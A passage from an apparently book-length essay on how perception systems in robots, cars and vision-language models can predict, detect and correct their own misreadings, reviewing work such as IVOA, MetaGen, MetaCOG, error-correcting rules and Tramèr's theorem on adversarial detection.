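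The researchers concluded that predicting failure from sensor data works better than using a model's own uncertainty, since an uncertainty estimate captures only some of the ways the model can fail. This is convincing for the measure they tested. But an average over a whole image is crude and could hide a large error about one thin trunk. The researchers expected a combination of both signals to work better than either alone.

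The drone's monitor adds little to an error record because it only flags a frame that the perception system will probably misread. It doesn't identify where in the frame the problem is or what the system will mistake it for.

### Learning which patches mislead

In 2019 Rabiee and Biswas, in *IVOA*, set out to find the location as well. The name stands for "introspective vision for obstacle avoidance". Their wheeled robot used two cameras and stereo software to decide where the floor ahead was free. For training, they gave it a Kinect, a depth sensor that works with infrared light, and let the two systems disagree:

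1. The stereo software checks a grid of points on the floor and decides for each whether the area within 10 centimetres is free of obstacles.
2. A second program answers the same question for the same points from the Kinect's measurements.
3. The training program compares the answers, treating the Kinect as correct. An obstacle that only the stereo software reports is a false positive, and one that only the Kinect reports is a false negative. If they agree, the point is a true positive or a true negative.
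4. The program works out where each point appears in the left camera's image, cuts out a patch of 100 by 100 pixels there and labels it with the outcome.
5. A convolutional network learns to predict the outcome from the patch alone.

No one has to label images by hand, and the robot doesn't need the Kinect once the monitor is trained, so one robot with a Kinect could train the monitor for a whole fleet. The Kinect works poorly in strong sunlight, which limited where the researchers could collect examples.

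When the robot is running, the monitor applies the network to overlapping patches and produces a map for each of the four outcomes. It also runs each patch through the network 20 times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. If the predictions vary a lot, the monitor marks the result as uncertain and can withhold it. Rabiee and Biswas tested the design on about six million patches from more than 1.4 kilometres of driving, indoors and out. On the 70 per cent of test data whose predictions varied least, the monitor predicted the right outcome more than 96 per cent of the time, averaged over the four outcomes. That was six percentage points better than on all the data.

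The researchers then grouped the patches where the monitor predicted failure. Two clusters stood out, one of reflections and glare and the other of dark edges at the foot of walls. The researchers also trained a monitor for a different stereo program and compared the two programs on the same scene. Both mistook a reflection on the tiles for a hole in the ground, but only the original program missed a wall without visible texture. The monitors predicted this difference correctly, so they had learned something about each program, not just how difficult the picture was.

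Because the stereo software has only two possible answers, the type of failure settles the last two fields of the record. For a puddle that reflects the sky, the monitor's prediction amounts to:

```
region:    left camera image, patch around the puddle
assigned:  "obstacle"
correct:   free floor
```

This works only because there are just two possible answers. A monitor that predicted a false positive from a gun detector would indicate that the object was not a gun, but not whether it was a bag, a phone or a bare hand.

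### From failure labels to error distributions

Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, turned the idea into a general theory. A perception module F takes in sensor data and sometimes earlier estimates, and outputs an estimate of something in the world. Its error is the difference between that estimate and the true value. The size and direction of the error depend on the scene, so one fixed error margin for the whole module would be wrong almost everywhere. Introspective perception is an operation I that turns the module into a predictor of its own errors:

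predicted error distribution = I(F)[sensor data, earlier estimates]

For example, a monitor could predict the probabilities that a depth estimate at one point in an image is much too near, about right or much too far. A planner can use these probabilities to weigh a short, risky route against a long, safe one, which it could not do with a plain warning. The examples of errors used to train the monitor come from a better sensor, as in IVOA, or from checking the perception module's estimates against one another as the robot moves.

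The researchers applied the second method to a robot that uses cameras to track its position while it maps its surroundings. The robot picks out distinctive points and follows them from frame to frame. Given how far it has moved, it can calculate where a fixed point should appear next, and any deviation is an error. A network trained on many such deviations learned to predict the likely error at every pixel. The robot then gave less weight to points in unreliable areas when it computed its position. The network learned to mark reflections, lens flare, passing pedestrians and the robot's own shadow without being given a list of possible causes.

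On a university campus, the monitor raised the average distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and cut the error in the robot's estimated movement from 9.2 to 5.85 per cent. In a simulated city, it raised the distance from 313 to 450 metres. The benefit depended on how difficult the scenes were. On KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings on which the original software never lost track, the average movement error was 0.77 per cent with or without the monitor. In fast turns in two of the simulated drives, the monitor made things worse, because the robot discarded doubtful points and could not find enough new ones.

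*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* also retests the claim that a separate monitor beats a network's own uncertainty, this time against stronger baselines. The task was to predict, for each pixel, whether a depth network would be wrong by more than a metre. One baseline, an "ensemble", trained three copies of the depth network from different random starts and estimated uncertainty from how much they disagreed. Another, "dropout", estimated it by running a single network three times with random parts switched off. The F1 score in the table combines false alarms and missed failures in one number, and the best possible score is 1.

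| Method | F1, familiar simulated district | F1, new simulated district | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | 0.69 | 0.65 | 17 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | 0.72 | 245 ms |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.67 | 245 ms |

The ensemble picked out failures best, especially in the new district. The separate monitor's probabilities matched the actual errors more closely in both districts, and it needed about a fifteenth of the time and less than a tenth of the memory. Its main advantage over good uncertainty estimates is therefore that it can run on a small robot. The other methods also needed tuning on known errors, because without it they predicted almost no failures.

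*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a route planner that used a monitor's predictions to learn to avoid places where the robot's vision was likely to mislead it. It had more than 80 per cent fewer navigation failures than planners that learned only from places where the robot had already failed. Most of the evidence came from simulation, with a further check on a real robot.

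### Error maps and causes

Marking failures pixel by pixel suits image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, pavement or person to every pixel. A monitor could learn to predict a single number for each image, such as the share of correctly classified pixels, which Daftry and colleagues suggested. But that share would be nearly 100% if the network misclassified only a distant child in a street scene, whereas an error map would show that the child's pixels were wrong. A program creates the training data for error maps by comparing the network's classes with the correct ones and marking each pixel where they differ. A second network then learns to predict these marks for new images.

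An error map can outline a region of any shape, which is more precise than a square patch. The system can look up the class that the segmentation assigned to the marked pixels, such as "road". But the map doesn't show which class is correct, because a mark means only that the assigned class is probably wrong, and a segmentation network may have twenty or more classes.

Some monitors are designed to identify the suspected cause instead. *Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View* (Hatfalvi, 2022) describes a monitor for a perception system that decides which block a robot can remove from a scene without damaging it. One part of the monitor detects blur and classifies its type. Another predicts failures from the light direction and camera angle. Knowing the cause can help the robot respond, for example by slowing down if motion is blurring its images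 or turning on a lamp if the scene is too dark. IVOA's clusters also pointed to causes, but a person had to look at the patches and recognise the glare.

The cause a monitor reports is still a guess about the particular case. An image can be blurred but misread for another reason, as the dispute over the lighting on the crisp packet at Kenwood illustrates. Hatfalvi's categories also cover only conditions someone thought of beforehand, whereas the robot's shadow turned up in Rabiee and Biswas's work although no one had listed it.

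### Monitors for cars in 2026

Research on automated driving now uses "introspection" as a standard term. *LFA* (2026) defines it as a perception system's ability to assess the reliability of its outputs at run time and to indicate possible failures. Ferreira and colleagues had earlier argued that two networks trained on the same data can behave differently on a new image, and that a monitor given only the image may miss the difference. The monitor in *LFA* instead uses activations from several layers of the detector and learns how much each layer matters for predicting an error. On driving benchmarks, it worked better than earlier single-layer monitors. It gives one verdict for the whole frame, which a car could use to decide whether to hand control to a person or pull over.

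Other groups focus on objects that a detector misses, which have no confidence score. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses missed objects that matter for safety, and *TRIM* (2026) does so for detectors that use lidar. *TRIM* tracks a summary of the detector's activations over several frames, because signs of trouble may build up before the detector loses an object. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, it distinguished failures from successes better than an otherwise identical monitor that used one frame. In an error record, such a warning would mark the assigned interpretation, "nothing there", as probably false, but it would not identify the missed object.

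Warnings about the whole car can be more useful to a passenger but less informative about perception. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) combines signals from several modules of Baidu's Apollo driving software to predict collisions in a simulator. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of safe frames caused a false alarm, it caught up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than earlier monitors. It took 2.49 milliseconds per prediction and gave a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. At ten frames a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm every two seconds of safe driving on average, so a car could not brake hard at each one. The warning also does not show whether the software has misread the road, planned badly or met a reckless driver.

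EvoEye does learn from the monitor's own errors. It looks for cases that the current monitor gets wrong, generates similar driving scenes and retrains the monitor on them. For dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, this raised the F1 score by up to 13.2 points more than other ways of choosing scenes did, with the same amount of simulated driving.

The car's response to a warning is a separate design problem. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor, and either can make the car reconfigure itself or continue in a reduced mode until it reaches a safe state. This is similar to how engineers treat a failing brake circuit, and it doesn't require knowing what the perception system got wrong.

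These papers report improvements over baselines that their own researchers chose and ran. Ferreira and colleagues give a reason for caution. In an earlier study, some of them re-tested several published monitors and got unsatisfactory results, although the original papers had reported good ones.

### Is "introspection" the right word?

A monitor can be useful without any access to the perception module's output. *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) takes this furthest, with a monitor that predicts how well a car's pedestrian detector will work at each location. The car drives the same route repeatedly and keeps a tally of good and bad detections for each place. In the simplest version, after k good detections out of n, the expected success rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2), so two good detections out of ten give 25 per cent. The car can then warn its driver about a difficult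 junction before setting off. The early warning is valuable because people can need up to 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car, according to research the paper cites. But because the warning comes before the camera has taken a picture of the junction, it cannot be a report about a particular output.

The same objection applies to the drone. Its monitor received the image but not the depth map, which Daftry and colleagues count as an advantage because the monitor can reject an image before the slower perception system has processed it. A monitor that works from the input alone has no introspective access in McDermott's sense while it is running, because it never receives the module's output. It is like a colleague who knows that someone misjudges distances in fog and can warn of an error without hearing their estimate.

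Engineers still have a reason to call this introspection. Daftry and colleagues define it as a robot's ability to assess how qualified it is to make a decision at a given moment, or to "know when it doesn't know". They apply the term to the whole robot, which contains both the perception system and the monitor. The monitor also learns from the perception system's own record, since its training compares that system's actual outputs with better measurements. IVOA made correct predictions for two different stereo programs, which shows that what a monitor learns can be specific to one module.

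This justifies using the word for knowledge of a tendency, such as "my stereo vision is unreliable near puddles". An error record describes a specific event, so producing one requires comparing the monitor's prediction with the module's output. If IVOA's monitor predicts a false positive at a patch where the stereo software has just reported an obstacle, the robot has grounds to distrust that report. If the software has correctly reported free floor there, the monitor is wrong, and the robot can discover this only by comparing the two.

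## How can a system find the correct reading as well as the error?

A monitor's warning and the perception module's output can together supply two parts of an error record, the region and the assigned interpretation. The third part, the correct interpretation, is more puzzling, because a system that had it would presumably have output it.

A system can get a better reading after its first one. Another sensor may measure the same thing differently, as touch did for McDermott's stick robot and the Kinect did for IVOA. The same sensor may get another view, as when a robot drives around a table and sees the back of a box it had labelled a television. Slower processing may extract more from the original image. A car needs a label within a fraction of a second, but a larger network can process the stored frame afterwards, and a VLM can go over a picture a second time. A background constraint, such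 as the fact that Toyota is not an American make, can rule out a reading without new data. A person can also supply the answer, as the reviewers did at Kenwood. Sometimes the better reading was already the network's second choice, and the new evidence only has to move it into first place.

All of these produce a second reading, which may be wrong too.

### Can a system check its readings against the world?

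Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, thinks this difficulty undermines most theories of representation. Many philosophers hold that an internal state represents flies because flies reliably cause it, or because evolution selected it for tracking flies. On either theory, a frog that has this state in front of a pebble is in error. But Bickhard points out in *Interaction and Representation* that only an outside observer could establish this, by comparing the frog's state with the pebble and with the history of the species. The frog can't make this comparison because it has access to the pebble only through its own representations. Checking one representation only produces another, so the check is circular. Bickhard concludes that no animal or machine can compare what its representation is supposed to represent with what is actually there.

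Bickhard's alternative starts from action. A frog near a fly can flick its tongue and eat, and something in the frog has to indicate that this action is available and how it should turn out. Bickhard makes the expected outcome an internal state of the frog, because an outcome in the outside world would itself need to be represented. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not enter the expected state, the anticipation has failed. This failure occurs inside the frog, so it can influence what the frog does next. Bickhard calls this "system detectable error", and adds in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* that only errors of this kind can guide a system's learning.

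A failed anticipation shows that at least one of the action's presuppositions was false, but not which one. The frog may have aimed at a pebble, or the fly may have escaped. A robot that tries to grip a mug and feels nothing may have misjudged the distance or reached for a picture of a mug. Bickhard's proposal therefore explains how a system could retract a reading, but the system would need some other way to find the correct one.

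Bickhard also claims that all representation is built from such anticipations, which an engineer need not accept. His point about circularity is correct, but a system can still discover an error without direct access to the world, because if two readings cannot both be true, at least one is false. Agreement between readings is also informative if they are unlikely to share a mistake. For example, touch is a good check on sight near water because refraction does not affect touch. The system also needs an assumption that connects the readings, such as that the stick kept its shape between them.

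### MetaGen: learning error rates without labels

MetaGen, a program that Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020) present in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, relies on this kind of comparison. It receives the labels that an object-recognition system outputs for several views of a scene, but not the images or the system's activations. From these labels, and without being given the correct answers, it infers which objects the scene contains, how often the recogniser misses each category of object, and how often the recogniser reports one that is not there.

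MetaGen seems to need the recogniser's error rates to work out what was in the scenes, but it also needs the contents of the scenes to work out the error rates. It starts from object permanence, the assumption that objects continue to exist when nobody sees them, which psychologists attribute even to infants. Under this assumption, all views of one scene contain the same objects, so any change in the labels between views must be the recogniser's mistake.

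In the researchers' example, the recogniser processes three views of some geometrical shapes. It outputs "cone, cylinder" for the first view, "cone, cylinder, sphere" for the second and "cone" for the third. A good explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and that the recogniser reported a false sphere once and missed the cylinder once. MetaGen therefore raises its estimates of how often the recogniser misses cylinders and invents spheres, and lowers its estimate of how often it misses cones. It applies the new estimates to the next scene. In symbols, it looks for combinations of scenes and error rates that have a high value of:

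P(rates, scenes | labels) ∝ P(rates) × product over scenes of [P(labels | scene, rates) × P(scene)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". There are too many combinations to try, so MetaGen keeps a collection of guesses, gives more weight to those that predict the labels well, and revises the collection after each scene.

A small calculation shows how error rates affect the verdict. Suppose a recogniser detects a chair in 90 per cent of the views that contain one and reports a false chair in 20 per cent of those that do not. Before processing any views, the program considers a chair as likely to be present as absent. The recogniser then reports a chair in one of three views. If errors in different views are independent, the probability that there is a chair is:

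(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) / [(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8)] = 0.009 / 0.137 ≈ 0.07

The program should reject the chair, because a recogniser this good is unlikely to miss a real one twice. A majority vote over the views would reach the same conclusion. But suppose a more cautious recogniser detects only 40 per cent of chairs and reports false ones in just 1 per cent of views. One detection in three views now gives a probability of about 0.94 that the chair is real. A program that has learned these rates should accept the chair, although two of the three views count against it.

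Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated recognisers with different error rates. Each recogniser processed 5 to 15 views of each of 75 scenes. MetaGen's accuracy in inferring what the scenes contained rose from 76.6 per cent at the start to 84.9 per cent after 40 scenes, compared with 8 per cent for chance. When it reanalysed all the scenes using its final estimates of the error rates, it reached 85.6 per cent. A majority vote scored 80.3 per cent, and a version of MetaGen that could not update its error rates scored 80.7 per cent.

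The gain averaged about five points but varied widely between recognisers. Most of the simulated recognisers made few errors, and for those a majority vote was nearly perfect. At the noise level where MetaGen helped most, it was right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for the vote.

### MetaCOG: from lists of labels to rooms

Real detectors also give positions, and a real camera does not keep every object in view. MetaGen's successor deals with both. Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCOG*, a paper that they published in final form in 2024, describe a program that reconstructs a three-dimensional room from the detections in a video. It needs to know where the camera was and which way it pointed in each frame. The program works roughly as follows:

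1. It proposes a set of objects, each with a category and a place in the room. The set stays the same throughout the video, and two objects cannot occupy the same space.
2. It calculates where each object should appear in each frame, given the camera's position.
3. It matches each detection to the nearest proposed object of the same category, if there is one within 200 pixels.
4. It counts detections without a matching object as hallucinations, and objects in view without a matching detection as misses.
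5. It updates its estimates of both error rates for each category, and adds, removes or moves objects to find a better explanation of the detections.

If there is an umbrella in the corner, a frame that includes the corner should normally produce an umbrella detection. Because the program tracks the camera's direction, it does not count an umbrella behind the camera as a miss. The approach also fits Bickhard's idea of anticipation, although the robot only has to move its camera.

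The researchers tested MetaCOG with three widely used neural detectors on 100 simulated rooms. Each room contained up to three objects from five categories: potted plants, chairs, bowls, televisions and umbrellas. A simulated camera recorded 20 frames as it moved around the room. MetaCOG learned the detectors' error rates from half of the videos, without labels, and the researchers used the other half for testing. After 20 videos, the mean squared error of its estimated rates had fallen by 94.9 per cent on average.

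The table gives accuracy on the test videos, where 1 is the best possible score. An object counts as correct if the system places a matching label inside the object's true bounding box, and every missing or extra object lowers the score. In the third column, the researchers kept the error rates at their starting values to check whether learning them mattered.

| Detector | Detector alone | MetaCOG, fixed rates | MetaCOG, learned rates |
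|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

MetaCOG improved on all three detectors, although for Faster R-CNN the confidence intervals overlap. The fixed rates made Faster R-CNN worse because they implied an average of one hallucination per category in every frame. The true figure was below 0.05, so the program rejected many objects that were really there. Berke and colleagues observe that a misleading model of one's own vision can be worse than none. For DETR, the fixed rates were about right. DETR's low score when used alone is partly due to the set-up, which took its five most confident detections in each frame even when the room held fewer objects.

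MetaCOG's output can also improve the detector. The researchers projected the objects it inferred back into the training images and used them as labels to retrain Faster R-CNN, which raised the detector's score from 0.69 to 0.81. With the retrained detector, MetaCOG reached 0.85. This retraining is close to what McDermott's perception tuner was meant to do, since the system generated the corrections itself.

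A second experiment used 40,000 simulated detectors and no spatial information. With learned rates, accuracy rose from 88.8 to 93.6 per cent over the first 40 scenes, compared with an average of 91.2 per cent with fixed rates. Learning the rates made little difference for very good detectors, because they made few errors.

MetaCOG can supply all three parts of an error record when a detector reports an object that is not there:

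```
region:    frame 12, around pixel (410, 265)
assigned:  "umbrella"
correct:   no umbrella there
```

MetaCOG is less suited to cases where the detector mistakes one object for another. If the detector labels a chair as an umbrella, MetaCOG counts a false umbrella and a missed chair, and another program would have to notice that they are in the same place. The MetaGen paper mentions an alternative, a confusion matrix, which would hold the probability of mistaking each category for every other. A system with such a matrix could represent the misreading as a single event, but for five categories it would have to learn 25 numbers instead of 10.

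### What the independence assumption hides

Both programs treat errors in different views as independent, an assumption the MetaCOG paper itself calls naive. In practice, whatever causes a detector to misread one view may cause it to misread the next. At Kenwood, the software followed the object over several frames, but every frame showed the same packet and the same hand.

Whether errors are independent can make a large difference. If the first recogniser in the earlier example reports a chair in all three views and its errors are independent, the probability of a real chair is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.008), or about 0.99. If any error it makes in one view always recurs in the other two, the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, the same as from a single view.

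Shared errors can also corrupt the learned rates. If a detector labels a poster of a chair as a chair in all 20 frames, the simplest explanation is that the room contains a chair. MetaCOG would then count 20 successful detections and raise its estimate of the detector's reliability. Knowing the camera's position helps with some illusions. A reflection shifts as the camera moves, so its detections may not match a single location in the room, but a poster stays where it is. The experiment probably contained few such illusions, since the rooms were simulated and all objects of a category had the same shape.

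The assumption of object permanence can also fail. If someone carries a chair out of the room halfway through the video, the program has to attribute the change to the detector. It would then record an error even though the detector was right both times.

### Rules that detect and rules that correct

A single image can also reveal a mistake if the labels contradict each other. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, analyse a method called error detecting and correcting rules. It adds learned rules to a finished network and does not need access to the network's weights. In their example, a network can give a picture of a car any of the labels "ford", "toyota", "dodge", "us" and "japan". One rule detects an error and another corrects it:

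```
If the network outputs "toyota" and "us", then "toyota" is an error.
If the network outputs "toyota" and "us", then the correct label is "dodge".
```

The contradiction alone does not establish either rule. The label "us" could be wrong, and even if "toyota" is wrong, the car could still be a Ford. A learning program has to learn from labelled examples which label is usually wrong and which replacement is usually right. People choose the conditions the program can use, such as a contradiction between labels or a disagreement with another network.

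The researchers assess rules by precision and recall. Precision for "toyota" is the share of cars with that label that really are Toyotas, and recall is the share of real Toyotas that get the label. When a detection rule deletes doubtful labels, precision changes by:

(share flagged / share not flagged) × (error rate among flagged − error rate overall)

Suppose a network labels 200 cars as Toyotas and is right about 150, a precision of 75 per cent. A rule flags and deletes 40 of the labels, 30 of which are wrong. Of the 160 that remain, 140 are right, so precision rises by 12.5 points to 87.5 per cent. The gain can also be calculated from the share of labels flagged (0.2) and the error rates among flagged labels (0.75) and all labels (0.25), as (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125. Recall falls slightly because the rule also deletes ten correct labels.

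A detection rule raises precision whenever the labels it flags are wrong more often than usual. Correcting those labels is harder. Suppose a rule changes flagged "toyota" labels to "dodge". Shakarian and colleagues prove that this cannot raise the precision for "dodge" unless the share of flagged cars that really are Dodges is higher than the network's existing precision for that label.

A system may detect its errors accurately and still be unable to correct them. For example, a rule might flag 100 items that a network has put in one class, of which 90 are wrong. Those 90 belong to ten other classes, nine in each. If the system relabels all 100 items as one of those classes, it gains nine correct answers and loses the ten it already had. If the network had already put 100 other items in the new class and been right about 80, precision for that class would fall from 80 to 44.5 per cent.

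Shakarian and colleagues explain that the network may be unable to tell the flagged items apart. It has already given them the most probable label. The flag shows that this label is a weak guess, but it does not make any alternative better. To find the correct label, the system needs new information that separates the items.

The theorem concerns precision for one class, so it does not rule out every useful correction. If 50 of the 100 flagged items belonged to the new class, relabelling them all would gain 50 correct answers and lose ten, but precision for that class would fall from 80 to 65 per cent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which mistakes do more harm.

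An earlier test of the method also treated detection and correction differently. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to networks that infer from satellite positioning data whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or travelling by bus or train. The rules could use the outputs of separate classifiers for each mode of travel and check whether the traveller was moving too fast for the assigned mode. The program learned detection rules by repeatedly adding the condition that caught the most errors, as long as recall did not fall below a set limit. For correction, it discarded any relabelling that was correct no more often than the network's existing labels for the new class.

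The rules detected errors in three networks with F1 scores of 0.969, 0.875 and 0.984. Accuracy rose only from 75.1 to 76.3 per cent for the first network and from 74.7 to 76.0 per cent for the second, and stayed at 75.5 per cent for the third. The rules caught 78 per cent of the second network's errors. If they did equally well in the accuracy test, where that network got about 25 per cent of the journeys wrong, they correctly flagged about 20 journeys in every 100, but the net gain was only 1.3 correct answers per 100.

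Outside information helped more. In another experiment, the researchers left walking and driving out of the training data, so the networks could not label those journeys correctly. When the rule-learning program received a fifth of the labelled examples from the missing classes, accuracy improved by 17 to 18 per cent, to 0.65 for all three networks. The rules supplied the new labels, but the program had learned those rules from data that already contained the right answers.

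### Slower processing and stronger constraints

Relabelling every flagged item in the same way is a crude form of correction. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), an overview of the field, suggests using an error signal that takes little computation to trigger processing that takes more. Psychologists describe something similar in people, who may have a quick feeling that an answer is wrong before they work out why. On this view, researchers should judge the signal by how well the whole system performs.

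One of his examples is a system that uses a language model to turn text into equations. Learned rules flag suspected errors, and a stronger model then tries to correct them. Only 48.8 per cent of the flags were right, but the system's overall accuracy was 87.7 per cent. False alarms do little harm here as long as the stronger model leaves correct answers unchanged. The overall accuracy does not show how much the flags contributed, because that would require testing the same system without them.

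Background constraints can sometimes replace the second model. Shakarian describes a Sudoku system in which one neural network fills in the grid, a second marks the entries that are probably wrong, and a conventional solver replaces them. The errors are mainly in reasoning, not reading, but the example shows when a constraint is strong enough to determine the correct answer. In a proper Sudoku, the remaining correct digits usually leave only one possibility for an erased square. The rule that Toyotas are not American is weaker because it excludes one combination of labels but leaves several others possible.

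Abductive inference applies the same idea to perception. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. Suppose a network reads a handwritten sum as 2 + 3 = 6, and the system assumes that the sum is correct. At least one symbol must be a misreading. If only one digit is wrong, the sum could be 3 + 3 = 6, 2 + 4 = 6 or 2 + 3 = 5. The network's own scores can help to choose between these. If 5 was a close second for the last digit and the other digits were clear, the system can complete its error record:

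```
region:    last digit
assigned:  "6"
correct:   5
```

Neither arithmetic nor the image would have been enough alone. Searching for explanations takes a lot of computation when there are many symbols, so recent work that Shakarian cites uses a network's activations to identify likely errors quickly before abduction begins.

Such a correction is reliable only if the constraint holds. If the sum comes from a child's homework, the page may really contain 2 + 3 = 6, and the system would replace an accurate reading with a false one. Uber's assumption that bicycles keep to their lanes failed in a similar way. Constraints are most dangerous in unusual situations, where perception systems also most need correction. Shakarian and colleagues leave open how a system with their rules could use consistency with background knowledge to correct errors as well as detect them.

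### When detecting an error is almost as hard as correcting it

For one kind of error, a reliable way to detect the error also provides a way to correct it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misread it. Networks are hard to protect against such attacks, so many researchers have tried to detect and reject altered inputs, which seemed easier than labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked.

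The proof measures the size of an alteration as a distance ε between two images. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly. Suppose also that for every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every alteration within half that distance:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
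2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts the original. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, the detector correctly labels every image it accepts, so the label must be right.

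Engineers use the same principle to protect messages from noise. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the result is neither 000 nor 111. The receiver can correct one flipped bit by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the result. A code that can detect twice as many errors as another code can correct is therefore no more powerful than that code. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to alterations of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector for alterations of size ε.

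The search in the second step would take far too long for a real network, so the result does not provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to make a classifier more robust just by using more computation on each image, and that the shortage of training data seems to be a bigger obstacle. A claim about a detector is therefore suspicious if it implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, even a slow one.

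Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied such a breakthrough. One had a claimed accuracy of 75 per cent against alterations of size 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at size 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30 per cent. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapted to the detector, and others later broke many of these detectors. For defences with mathematical guarantees, the figures matched the theorem closely. The best detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37 per cent at one size of alteration, and the best classifier had 39 per cent at half that size.

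The theorem has three main conditions. The detector must accept the original image and label it correctly. It must handle every alteration within the limit, including the worst one an attacker could find. The measure of an alteration's size must be a true distance, so that two alterations of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The theorem does not cover stickers and other patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which does not meet the third condition.

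Ordinary misreadings fail the first condition. When a network labels an unaltered photograph of a crisp packet as a gun, there is no guarantee that a correctly read original lies a short distance away. Slightly different versions of the photograph may well get the same wrong label. A monitor for ordinary misreadings also has an easier task, because it only has to work on most of the images the system encounters, and nobody is searching for the exceptions. Good results from such a monitor therefore do not imply a breakthrough in classification, so Tramèr's theorem is no reason to doubt them.

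This is also why the theorem is compatible with the limit that Shakarian and colleagues found. A small adversarial alteration leaves the correct reading nearby, so a system that rejects the image can search near it. A flag on an ordinary misreading doesn't show where to look, so the system has to get the correct reading from another sensor, another view, a constraint or a person.

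## Do a model's internal states hold what its answer gets wrong?

A VLM that misreads an image may also hold the correct reading in its activations, because it computes much more about the image than it writes in its answer. If it calls a blue banana yellow, a probe may still read "blue" from its activations. Researchers have searched activations for each part of the error record and for signs of what kind of failure occurred.

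### Telling a misreading from a missing fact

A system should write an error record only if it misread the image. To separate misreadings from other failures, Vo and colleagues put each picture and question through a series of tests that they call an attribution tree:

1. **Recognition.** They ask the model whether the picture shows the true entity, and then whether it shows each of three wrong ones of the same type, such as three other mammals. The model passes if it says yes to the first and no to the rest, which random answers would achieve one time in 16. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
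2. **Visual evidence.** They take pictures that the model recognises and gradually add blur, noise and compression and lower the resolution. The first version that the model no longer recognises gets the label "visual-evidence failure".
3. **Answer.** If the model recognises the entity and answers the original question correctly, the label is "success".
4. **Factual access.** If it recognises the entity but answers wrongly, they ask again with the entity's name in the question. A correct answer now means "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one means "unknown fact".

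The questions came from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and from a set about plants and animals from iNaturalist. The researchers dropped every question that any of their models could answer from a blank white picture, which left 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 from the iNaturalist set. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which all have public weights.

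Most of the wrong answers came from unknown or unrecallable facts rather than misreadings. "Unknown fact" accounted for 51 to 64 per cent of the iNaturalist questions, depending on the model, and about 37 per cent of the PopVQA questions. "Unrecallable fact" added 13 to 21 per cent on both. "Unknown entity", the label closest to a misreading, covered 6 to 26 per cent on iNaturalist and 9 to 23 per cent on PopVQA. That label is broad, because a model that answers yes to every name also fails the recognition test.

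The researchers then trained a probe for each decision in the tree on activations recorded before the model generated its first word. Some probes used activations from the last image token, and others used those from the last eight tokens of the prompt. The table gives the best result for each decision, averaged over the four models. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect probe scores 100, and the score for guessing depends on how common the outcome is.

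| Decision | Best activations | Probe | Best signal from the finished answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | Last image token | 86.7 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Did image quality prevent recognition? | Last image token | 97.0 | 59.1 | 31.4 |
| Will the model answer correctly? | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 56.2 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unknown or only unrecallable? | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 52.4 | 49.8 |

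Activations therefore give some warning of a misreading before the model answers, and a better one than confidence scores computed from the answer afterwards. The last probe, however, did only slightly better than guessing. The 97.0 is also less impressive than it looks, because the visual-evidence failures all came from pictures the researchers had degraded, while the unknown entities were in untouched pictures. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting blur or compression. Vo and colleagues call this branch a controlled stress test and do not claim to have solved natural cases.

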